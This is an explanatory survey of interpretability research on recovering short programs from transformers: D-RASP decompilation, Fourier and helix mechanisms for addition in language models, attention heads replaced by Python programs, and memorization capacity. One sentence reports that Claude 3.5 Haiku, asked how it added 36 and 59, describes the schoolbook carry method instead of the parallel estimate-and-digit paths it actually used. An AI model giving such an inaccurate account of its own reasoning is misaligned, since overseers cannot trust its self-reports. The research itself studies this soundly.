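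## Recovering RASP programs from trained transformers

The neural networks that decompile Tracr models work only on weights that Tracr produced. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for transformers trained in the ordinary way. The method rewrites the whole network as a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, then shortens the program while checking that its outputs still match the network's.

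Huang and colleagues tried the method on small GPT-2-style networks with one, two or four layers. Each network learned a single task, such as sorting, from inputs of up to 50 tokens. They then tested each network on inputs of up to 150 tokens to see whether it had learned a rule that also works on longer inputs, which is called length generalization.

### Translating the network exactly

A residual stream vector is hard to read because it mixes information from many sources. D-RASP keeps these sources separate. A program starts with two variables at each position, `token` and `pos`. Each is a list with a 1 in the entry for the current value and zeros elsewhere, like Tracr's categorical variables. The network's embedding tables, E and P, turn these lists into vectors, so the stream starts as E·token + P·pos.

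An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying the stream at one position, a matrix M (the product of the head's query and key matrices), and the stream at the other. Each stream is the sum of a token term and a position term, so multiplying out gives four scores: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. D-RASP has a `select` line for each. The rows and columns of M don't correspond to individual tokens, but those of EᵀME, the matrix for the token-with-token score, do, so each of its entries is the score between two particular tokens.

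Two `aggregate` lines then average `token` and `pos` over the positions so far, with weights that depend on the sum of the four scores. Another line applies the MLP, five `project` lines convert the variables into logits, and a last line adds the logits and makes the prediction. The program for one layer with one head has 13 lines in total.

The translation assumes that the network can work without dividing by the standard deviation when it normalizes the stream. Before each layer, GPT-2 subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies learned constants. The standard deviation depends on all the terms in the stream together, so a program can't divide by it and still keep the terms separate. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the division with multiplication by a fixed number, trained to change the outputs as little as possible. They prove that the translation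 is exact for any network that doesn't need the division. In practice, they generally accept a network if it gives the same answers as before on at least 90% of inputs. They point out that other researchers have fine-tuned language models to work almost as well without the division.

### From 16 million lines to three

The program grows quickly with the number of layers, because each head creates its own average of every existing variable. With four heads, a layer turns each variable into five, the original and four averages. Splitting each MLP into one piece per variable then doubles the total. A network with four layers of four heads therefore goes from 2 variables to 20, 200, 2,000 and then 20,000.

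Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables. The fourth layer alone needs 4 × 2,000 × 2,000 = 16 million of them, and the whole program has 16,201,616 lines. A network of this shape with a 256-dimensional stream has about 3.1 million weights in its layers, so at this stage the program is much longer than the weights. Three kinds of simplification then shorten it:

1. The method prunes connections by intervening on them. Each connection gets an adjustable gate that can replace the information passing through it with a constant. Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output probabilities close to the original ones. It starts with connections between whole heads and MLPs and only then moves on to smaller pieces, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.
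2. It tries to replace each remaining MLP with a function from a small library. One of these puts a 1 at the largest entry of a list and zeros elsewhere. If no function fits well enough, the MLP stays, and researchers work out what it does from sample inputs and outputs.
3. It tries to replace each remaining matrix with a named pattern, such as `k==q`, which matches equal items, or `k==q-1`, which picks out the preceding position. If no pattern fits, it pushes the matrix's entries towards zero and whole numbers.

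Huang and colleagues count decompilation as a success if at least one pruned program has a match accuracy of at least 90%, and they keep the shortest such program.

The network with 16,201,616 lines had learned to name the most frequent letter in a string. Only three lines were left after pruning:

- `a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)` averages `token` over all positions so far with equal weight, which gives each letter's share of the input.
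- `logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(q==k), ...)` uses each letter's share as its score, multiplied by a large constant. The part omitted here keeps the markers at the beginning and end of the string out of the running.
- `prediction = softmax(logits1)` turns the scores into probabilities.

For "banana" between its two markers, the shares are 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n", and 1/8 each for "b" and the two markers, so the answer is "a". A second network for the same task had only one layer. Its translation started at 56 lines and ended up as an equivalent three-line program.

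### Copying with an induction head

Another network learned to copy a list of distinct numbers. Given 31, 7, 52 and a separator, it has to write 31, 7, 52 and then an end marker. The recovered program has two attention steps.

In the first step, every position looks at the position before it and stores the token it finds there:

| Token | start | 31 | 7 | 52 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
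| Stored previous token | none | start | 31 | 7 | 52 |

In the second step, the current position attends to an earlier position whose stored token matches its own token, and copies that position's token. Suppose the network has just written 31. The only position that stores 31 is the one that holds 7, so the network writes 7 next. It gets from 7 to 52 in the same way. Special rules handle the start and end of the list. At the separator, where nothing has been written yet, the program selects the first number. After 52, no number is left to copy, and a constant bias in favour of the end marker stops the output.

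An attention head that performs the second step is called an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues described such heads in language models in 2022, and other researchers had proposed this mechanism for the copying task. The decompiler recovered this mechanism automatically and could describe every matrix in the program with named patterns. A network that copies lists backwards instead retrieves the token before the earlier occurrence.

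The procedure requires the numbers to be different. If two positions stored 7, the head would mix their tokens.

### Counting brackets and sorting numbers

For formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), the networks predict which symbols may come next. One language consists of balanced brackets nested at most four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. The network has to count the brackets still open.

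The recovered program uses the start marker's share as its unit, much as Tracr's counting operation does. After a, a, b, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for a and 1/4 for b. The share for a exceeds the share for b by one unit, so one bracket is open. An MLP then allows a if this difference is less than four units, b if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is exactly zero.

The sorting program finds the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one written. Its attention scores are highest for numbers slightly above the last one written and lower for those further above it. An MLP then picks the number that receives the most attention. When no larger number exists, attention spreads out over the list, which causes the MLP to end the output.

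### The length-generalization conjecture

In their 2024 RASP length-generalization conjecture, Zhou and colleagues proposed that if a short RASP program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to be right on longer ones too. The conjecture is plausible because such a program applies the same operations to inputs of any length. Earlier researchers had found that networks generalized on tasks with suitable programs, but had not shown that the networks ran those programs.

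Huang and colleagues counted a network as length-generalizing if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. For each task, they used the network that generalized best among many with different sizes and training settings.

| Tasks | Number | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, generalized | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, did not generalize | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, generalized | 14 | 9 |
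| Formal languages, did not generalize | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying with repeats. Parity and addition are weak evidence about length because the networks had not fully learned those tasks. On inputs of up to 50 tokens, the addition network was right 50% of the time and the parity network 93.9%. The successes also include some very easy cases. For example, the program for the language of strings made only of ones has a single line and ignores its input.

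It is fairer to compare networks trained on the same task. The method decompiled a two-layer network that copied sequences without repeated tokens and was 99% accurate on the longest inputs. It failed on a four-layer network that was perfect up to 50 tokens, 8.3% accurate from 51 to 100 tokens, and always wrong on longer inputs. Across 31 networks for algorithmic tasks, including snapshots saved during training, the method worked on exactly the 13 that generalized.

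The match is weaker in a larger experiment, in which Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts for each of the eight tasks. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 could be decompiled, but at least three networks in each group were not in the other.

The random starts also show that the existence of a short program for a task doesn't guarantee generalization. Short programs exist for counting from one number to another, yet only one of the ten counting networks generalized. None of the ten networks trained on a task that interleaves three majority votes did. A short program may therefore make generalization possible without making it likely in any particular training run. The decompiled networks support a somewhat different claim, that networks that generalize often run a short program.

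When several networks for a task could be decompiled, their programs were often similar. Pruning left the ten networks for finding the most frequent letter with seven different arrangements of parts, but all ten gave the same program because the program doesn't record which head performs each operation.

### What a failed decompilation shows

Decompilation failed for five of the 14 networks that generalized on formal languages, each time because the network relied on the division in layer normalization. But all five languages have short Python programs. For example, `'000' not in s` checks that a string doesn't contain three zeros in a row, and `len(s)%4==0` checks that a string of a's has a length divisible by four. Decompilation can therefore fail even when a short program gives the same answers as the network.

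A short D-RASP program clearly also exists for brackets nested at most three deep, because the program for depth four would work with its limit changed to three. Networks for depths two, four and twelve all gave versions of that algorithm. The depth-three network may use the same algorithm in a form that needs the division, or it may do something else.

Another of the five formal languages shows that the choice of programming language matters. It contains the strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Membership is easy to check in Python, but theoretical work predicts that C-RASP, the dialect most closely linked to length generalization, can't express it. The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity doesn't apply to C-RASP, because it covers only programming languages that can run any program, and a simple function may have no program in a restricted language.

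Huang and colleagues don't claim that their method works on every network. They mainly argue that networks which fail to generalize probably rely on rules of thumb with no short program, so a failed decompilation is a finding about the network. They accept that the method can also miss a short program, either because the network needs the division or because its MLPs can't be split, but say this appears to be uncommon. That seems optimistic for formal languages, where the method missed a short program in five of the 14 networks that generalized.

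The test itself may also cause some failures, because a network that doesn't generalize makes erratic mistakes on long inputs, and a program has to reproduce those mistakes to match it. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but did badly on long inputs, and repeated the decompilation on the short inputs only. It worked for three of them. The other three matched almost none of their original answers after the division was removed.

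Keeping the division didn't help much either, since most of the networks that could not be decompiled still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90%. Some networks therefore seem to compute simple functions in a complicated way, at least when described in terms of their heads and MLPs.

### How many bits are in three lines?

A single line of D-RASP can refer to a whole matrix or MLP, so the number of lines can be a poor measure of a program's length. In the published programs, named patterns and functions replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. The rest contain numbers taken from the network or fitted to it.

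| Task | Lines | Numbers inside the program | Weights in the network's layers | Match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 3 | None | 786,432 | 99% |
| Sorting | 5 | A table of at least 150 × 150, and an MLP | 786,432 | 90% |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 9 | A table of at least 4,096 × 4,096, and others | 1,572,864 | 91% |

The program for finding the most frequent letter has three lines and 128 characters, or 1,024 bits, while the weights in the one-layer network take up 25 million bits. A Python version that ignores ties has only 23 characters: `max(set(t),key=t.count)`.

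The sorting program's table has at least 22,500 entries, which take 180,000 bits even at eight bits each. A person who understands the table can replace it with a short rule, such as `min(x for x in t if x>c)`, where c is the number just written. But the 90% match accuracy applies to the program with its table and MLP, not to the short rule.

The third network copies lists in which single numbers can repeat but no pair of adjacent numbers does. It combines each token with the two before it into one variable with at least 16³ = 4,096 possible values, and a `select` line compares these values with each other. Written out in full, the table for that line has at least 16.8 million entries, more than ten times the number of weights in the network's layers.

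A snapshot from earlier in training gave a different program for the same task. This earlier program compares two tokens separately and adds the scores, so it needs no such variable. Both programs have nine lines, and the network was about equally accurate at both stages, but the later program is much longer in bits.

The other drawback is that a recovered program can fail to match the transformer on some inputs. Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% match threshold by common sense, and its strictness depends on the task. For sorting and copying, the program has to match every token of the output. With 75 output tokens and independent errors, matching 90% of whole outputs would require matching about 99.86% of individual tokens. The threshold is much more lenient for tasks with a single answer.

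A program that matches the network on 99% of strings in the most-frequent-letter task needs about 0.13 bits of corrections per string, according to the error-correction formula with 30 possible output tokens. The program and its corrections therefore become longer than the weights after about 195 million strings, and there are 309 million strings of six letters alone. The program is a short description of nearly all the network's answers, but not of its exact behaviour on every input. Some of the corrections would only reproduce the network's mistakes, since the program outputs the right letter slightly more often than the network does.

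Replacing matrices and MLPs with named versions can also lower the match. The match fell from 92% to 80% for one of the interleaved majority vote programs, and from 94% to 86% for one of the counting programs. Each task has another published program whose match stays above 90%.

### Networks designed to be read as code

*Learning Transformer Programs*, by Friedman, Wettig and Chen, modifies the transformer so that its design guarantees a readable program, without a decompiler of this kind. The modified transformer appends each head's output to a list of separate variables, whereas an ordinary transformer adds it to a shared vector. The variables hold categories, and training pushes each part of the network to make definite choices about what to read.

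An earlier method for recovering programs from trained networks, MIPS (Michaud and colleagues, 2024), works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and apply the same update to a hidden state at every step. MIPS approximates the hidden state with whole numbers and searches for formulas that describe the update. The same formulas apply at every step, so the program can run on inputs of any length. MIPS works only if a limited set of values can represent the hidden state.

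*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream is a list of ordinary numbers. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP typically reads two numbers and produces one. Early in training, each component reads a blend of its possible inputs. The blend gradually narrows until each component reads only specific inputs.

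To extract the program, Zhang and colleagues check whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest of the recent values. For each MLP, they use software that searches for a formula to fit its inputs and outputs. In one task, the network has to decide whether the current bit x and the previous bit y differ. The extracted code amounts to

−0.56 × [3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61] + 0.17x + 0.17y.

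This multiplies out to 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01, which is within 0.02 of the right answer for all four pairs of bits. Rounding the coefficients to whole numbers gives the exact rule, x + y − 2xy.

On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfect on 20, while MIPS was perfect on 21. The Discrete Transformer did worst at predicting motion in a magnetic field, where its program was right 2% of the time. MIPS can't handle tasks with continuous values, such as a falling object's height, but the Discrete Transformer produced accurate programs for five of them. The comparison leaves out tasks from the MIPS benchmark whose rules the formula search could not express.

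The restrictions limit what the network can compute. A head that copies one number can't average over a whole string the way the program for finding the most frequent letter does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks which combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. Extra heads and MLPs also tend to duplicate each other, which makes the extracted program longer but no more accurate.

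Designers can influence which program the network learns. In a task about a mass on a spring, the network usually learns to compute each position from the two before it and the current input, as yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. When Zhang and colleagues hid those two positions, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ instead. The rules are equivalent, since using the first rule to replace yₜ₋₁ gives the second. The program a researcher recovers therefore depends on both the task and what the network could read.

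## Programs inside pretrained language models

Almost all the trained networks in the earlier cases learned a single task. A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text, so any procedure it has for arithmetic shares weights with what it has learned about grammar, geography and everything else. Researchers have looked for short programs in these models mainly by studying addition, because they know the right answers and can test every pair of small numbers. For numbers from 0 to 99, there are 10,000 pairs and 199 possible sums, so a table of answers takes about 76,400 bits, while the program `a+b` takes 24 bits.

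### Waves for the size and waves for the last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. (They are not the Zhou and colleagues who proposed the length-generalization conjecture.) The model got 99.74% of unseen sums right. The researchers converted each layer's output into logits for the possible answers and used the Fourier transform to split these logits into waves, as Nanda and colleagues had done for modular addition.

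A few waves stood out. Long ones raise the logits of all numbers near the answer. Short ones, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise the logits of numbers that have the right remainder when divided by the period. For 15 + 93, a wave of period 10 raises the logits of 98, 108 and 118 equally. The long waves therefore only need to narrow the answer down to a range such as 102 to 110, where 108 is the only number with the right last digit.

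To test whether the model depends on these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed them from the outputs of its layers and measured accuracy again:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in the MLP layers, the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without the short waves in the attention layers, they were off by less than 6. The model therefore needs both kinds of wave, but it may need other things too.

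The short waves come from pretraining. The same architecture, trained only on addition from random weights, reached 94.4% accuracy without them, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when Zhou and colleagues gave it fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model. Their main results are for a fine-tuned model, so they also examined GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning and found similar waves. Of the wrong answers, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of ten.

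### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with six to eight billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that each model represents a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, the points representing the numbers would form a helix, rising steadily as they go around a circle.

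To test this account, the researchers run the model on a sum with a different first number and replace the residual stream at that number with the vector the helix formula predicts for a. They measure how much this raises the logit of the answer to a + b. In GPT-J, inserting the real vector for a raised the logit by 8.34, and the helix vector raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A standard statistical summary of the vectors, also with nine quantities, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial in a raised it by 3.09.

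In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn this helix into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, so their evidence doesn't distinguish it from the pizza algorithm. They accept that the clock algorithm may be one of several methods a model uses. They also found that the helix for the sum has less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

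The helix describes how GPT-J represents a number with only nine quantities, but nobody has an equally compact description of how the model adds numbers. Converting the nine quantities into the model's 4,096-dimensional residual stream takes 36,864 coefficients at each layer. About 1% of the model's neurons (4,587) are enough to complete 80% of the prompts correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each of these neurons' inputs with a formula that has 27 fitted numbers, and the formulas gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. At 32 bits each, the fitted numbers take four million bits, about 50 times as many as the table of answers.

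### Two paths in Claude

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum and another computes its last digit exactly, and combining them gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

In the technique described in *Circuit Tracing*, researchers train a more readable network to stand in for the model's MLP layers, then trace which parts of that network influence the answer. The replacement's outputs match the original model's in only about half of cases. Anthropic also warns that the traces capture a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and may include artifacts of the method.

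The parts themselves are probably not artifacts, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of parts in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. For example, one neuron tracks the last digit of the sum and another tracks the tens digit.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, but came to a different conclusion. They first looked for the attention heads and MLP layers that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. When they replaced the activity of all other heads and MLP layers with its average, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept 96% of its performance, as measured by the logit of the right answer. For each operation, they then narrowed the later MLP layers down to 200 neurons in each of 16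 layers, or 3,200 in total.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one active neuron responds whenever the result is between 150 and 180. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little to the logits of some answers, and 158 gets the highest total. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one such pattern.

Removing all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and cut accuracy on other problems by less. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 25 best-matching neurons per layer for each problem reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training examined. The final set of neurons built up gradually, with no sign of the sudden switch seen in grokking.

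Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorizing the answers or following an algorithm. A rough estimate of the bag's length supports this description. If each rule takes 50 bits for its type, range and strength, 3,200 rules take 160,000 bits. The smaller Llama model has a single token for each number up to 1,000, and a table of all additions within that range takes about five million bits. The bag is about 30 times shorter than the table but thousands of times longer than `a+b`. This estimate understates the bag's length, since rules that short could only approximate the neurons.

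### How far 2026 work settles the dispute

The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to all sums ending in 5 implements a heuristic, but its response also follows a wave of period 10. Researchers still disagree about whether such neurons implement unrelated rules or are parts of one coordinated procedure.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found strong evidence of coordination in Llama 3.1 8B. They located the directions in the residual stream that carry the sum, then looked for neurons that write to them. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, do so strongly. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%.

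The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to its own plane in the residual stream, where its neurons' outputs add up to an arrow. The arrow's angle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by the group's period. For 18 + 4, the arrows for periods 5, 10 and 20 all point to 2, because dividing 22 by any of these leaves a remainder of 2. Two neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones, and removing only those two shifts probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

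The model also uses these neurons for other tasks. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the stream from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model answered with the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. The shared addition step resembles a subroutine that several programs call, and it is hard to explain if the model has unrelated rules for each task.

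The 28 neurons are still much larger than a one-line program. They have about 344,000 weights, or 5.5 million bits at the usual 16 bits each, and other layers have to supply their inputs and convert their outputs. The number of parts also depends on how one divides the layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes the same layer with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using parts that are rarely active. The transcoder has 87 parts involved in addition, and removing them reduces accuracy to 30.6%.

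Longer numbers need a different procedure, because the model has to write the answer one token at a time. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the highest digit first, so it has to know the carry from the lower columns before it writes their digits. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. Together they add 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

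The model's final-layer vectors vary smoothly with this amount, and Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates it with some random error. An amount of 0.99 should give no carry, but if the model estimates it as 1.01, the next digit will be one too high. This explains why the model's mistakes are often off by one, and why a short formula can predict where they are likely. Most of this evidence comes from reading information out of the model's activity, which is weaker evidence about its procedure than the effects of removing neurons.

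*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests that pretrained models might lack the schoolbook algorithm because their training text never required them to carry digits systematically. A small transformer trained on multiplication, with the numbers in a suitable format, did develop an explicit representation of the carry. On present evidence, Llama appears to add small numbers using a coordinated procedure whose individual neurons resemble heuristics. It is less clear how well this describes other models or other arithmetic operations.

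### Replacing attention heads with Python programs

Addition suits the search for short programs unusually well. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) attempted the broader task of writing a program for every attention head in four language models: BERT-base and GPT-2-small (144 heads each), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and a three-billion-parameter Llama model (672).

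For each head, they recorded how it distributed its attention on sentences from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. They gave a summary of these records to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and prompted it to write a Python function that predicts the head's attention from the text alone. They then gave Claude examples of where the function did best and worst, and had it revise the function once. This produced 1,664 programs, one per head, and cost about $150.

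A program's score measures how much its predicted attention overlaps with the real attention. Each pair of positions has a real and a predicted share of attention, and the score is the sum of the smaller share from each pair divided by the sum of the larger share from each pair. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and 20% to the second, a program that predicts 100% for the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 67%.

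A program written for one head often fitted another head better, so Hayes and colleagues chose the best program for each head from the whole collection. With these programs, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama, though an appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%). BERT's heads, which attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, were harder to match.

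They then ran the models with programs in place of the real attention patterns, starting with the best-matched heads, and measured the effect on perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama, which would take a perplexity of 20 to 23.2. Using programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads replaced.

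Some of the replaced heads do very little. Many of the best-matched ones attend almost entirely to the first token. In TinyLlama, deleting heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them until about a quarter were gone, but in GPT-2 and Llama, deletion raised it more than replacement at every level tested. Scores on six question-answering tests also held steady with up to 30 to 40% of the heads replaced, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-2 did about as well on those tests with up to half its heads deleted.

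Replacing 25% of the heads in GPT-2-small with programs replaces only about 3% of the model's weights. A program determines only where a head attends, while the head's original weights still determine what it copies and how it changes the residual stream. The programs therefore replace only the query and key matrices, which in 36 heads have about 3.5 million of the model's 124 million weights. Some programs may also be effectively longer than their source code, because they can call language-processing libraries that contain their own dictionaries and trained parsers.

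A 16% rise in perplexity adds about 0.21 bits per token, since log₂ 1.16 ≈ 0.21. If GPT-2's rise was close to the average, these extra bits would exceed the 113 million bits of replaced weights after about 530 million tokens.

### Facts have no short program

A rule can replace a table of sums because sums follow a pattern, but no similar rule can replace a list of people's birthdays or phone numbers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves this for networks by counting. A network with W weights of b bits each can have at most 2^(bW) different behaviours. If each of K questions can have any of V answers, there are V^K possible sets of facts. To be able to store any of these sets, the network needs at least K × log₂ V bits. A million facts with 1,000 possible answers each therefore need about ten million bits. The same argument applies to programs, because there are too few short programs to cover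 every possible set of facts.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network can store by training GPT-style transformers on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token takes 11 bits to encode, so a sequence takes 704. After training, they calculated how many bits each sequence took to encode using the model's predictions. If a sequence took 100 bits, the model had stored the other 604.

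Adding these savings over the training set gives the total stored. As the training set grows, the total rises and then levels off at the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits in each weight store nothing useful. These figures are lower limits, because a better training method might store more.

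Other set-ups give different numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter from models trained on invented biographies. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses a later version of this test and counts about 47.6 bits for each person, excluding the name. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range, well above the 0.8 or so that Song and Ye measured.

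GPT-2-XL, the model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned for addition, has 1,556,075,200 parameters. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model this much larger than those tested, its capacity is 5.6 billion bits, or 700 megabytes, enough for about eight million of the random sequences. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store the biographies of about 65 million invented people.

### One skill or the whole model

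If GPT-2-XL were filled to capacity with random data, then by the counting argument a program with the same behaviour would almost certainly need about 5.6 billion bits. The weights take 24.9 billion bits at 16 bits each, so they would be at most about 4.4 times as long as the program, compared with 100,000 times for the modular addition network.

Ordinary text is not random, so this limit doesn't carry over directly to real language models. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on text memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. When trained on more text than that, the models memorized less and relied more on general patterns. Nobody knows how much of a typical model's capacity holds facts that no rule can predict, but it could be a large share. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database,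 would take about a trillion parameters.

A language model's training script isn't a short description of the model either, because, unlike a script for arithmetic, it needs a huge body of text. Morris and colleagues report that one model with eight billion parameters takes up about 32 gigabytes and its training text about seven terabytes, more than 200 times as much.

Compression provides the best direct evidence of a gap for whole models. Morris and colleagues note that language models keep much of their usefulness with fewer than 2 bits per parameter, an eightfold reduction from 16 bits. Even this much compression changes some of the models' outputs. No one has found a program that does everything a language model does and is thousands of times shorter.

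The evidence of a large gap is much better for a single skill. Llama 3.1 8B gets 98% of the 10,000 small sums right, so `a+b` plus corrections for its 200 or so mistakes takes about 3,000 bits. The table of answers takes 76,400 bits, and the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified take 5.5 million. GPT-J makes many more mistakes, so the program and corrections for its answers take about 22,000 bits. There is no exact figure for the gap in either model, because the weights used for addition are also used for other tasks, and it isn't clear how many of them to count.

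A model as a whole might have no short program even if each of its skills does. If GPT-2-XL had 1,000 skills and each took 10,000 bits to describe, together they would take ten million bits, only about 0.2% of what the model can memorize.

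## What theory says about the size of the gap

### Most functions have no short program

There are 2^m − 1 strings of zeros and ones shorter than m bits, so fewer than 2^m functions can have a program shorter than m bits. A table of answers that takes N bits can specify about 2^N different functions. If m is much smaller than N, only a tiny share of those functions can have a program that short.

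Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions from a set of 19 numbers to itself. A table for such a function takes 80.7 bits. Fewer than one in 1.8 trillion of these functions can have a program shorter than 40 bits, or five characters. For tables as large as the one for addition modulo 113, the share with programs shorter than 1,000 bits has more than 25,000 zeros after the decimal point.

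The same limit applies to weights, so for a typical function neither a program nor a network can be much shorter than the table.

### Trained networks are not random draws

If training picked at random among all the functions that fit the training examples, the chosen function would almost certainly have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than functions. It would also be useless on new inputs.

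Suppose a learner in the 19-number example has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and exactly one in 19 of them gives any particular answer for 0, so picking one at random is no better than guessing the answer. But the network trained on addition modulo 113 got all of its roughly 8,900 unseen pairs right. A function picked at random from those that fit its training data would do this with a probability of about 1 in 113^8,900, so training must be much more likely to produce some functions than others.

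Ebtekar and colleagues prove that this preference can't come entirely from data. Experience with earlier tasks doesn't help by itself, because any record of past tasks is compatible with every possible next task. A trained network's preference must come at least partly from its design and training procedure.

Some of the bias towards simple outputs may come from a layered design itself, before any training. Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, proves that adding depth to a layered machine moves the distribution of its outputs towards algorithmic probability, under which an output becomes roughly half as likely with each extra bit in its shortest program. With still more depth, the outputs collapse to the constants true and false. The proof is for an idealized machine and does not cover trained transformers.

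Counting therefore doesn't show how often trained networks have short programs. It applies directly only when the training data are arbitrary, as with memorized facts.

### How the known cases were chosen

The known cases can't be used to estimate how often trained transformers implement short programs, either, because researchers didn't choose them at random. They picked modular addition, finding a maximum, sorting and parity because they knew each task has a short program. For compiled networks, they started with a program and translated it into weights.

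If a network answers such a task correctly, a short program can produce the same answers, however the weights compute them. The 72-bit expression `(a+b)%113` describes the addition task, and Nanda and colleagues knew it before training the network. They discovered the procedure the network uses. These cases show that very large gaps are possible, but they are poor evidence of how common such gaps are.

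A fairer sample would include networks whether or not anyone knows a program for their task, and would count the failures. Hayes and colleagues have come closest so far, by writing a program for every attention head in four language models. Their programs matched the heads only partly and replaced only a small share of the weights.

Failures would be hard to interpret, though, because no general method can prove large lower bounds on the Kolmogorov complexity of a particular function.

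### The smallest network for a given program

The known gaps are for weights that training or a compiler happened to produce. In *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) asks how small the weights could be if chosen optimally.

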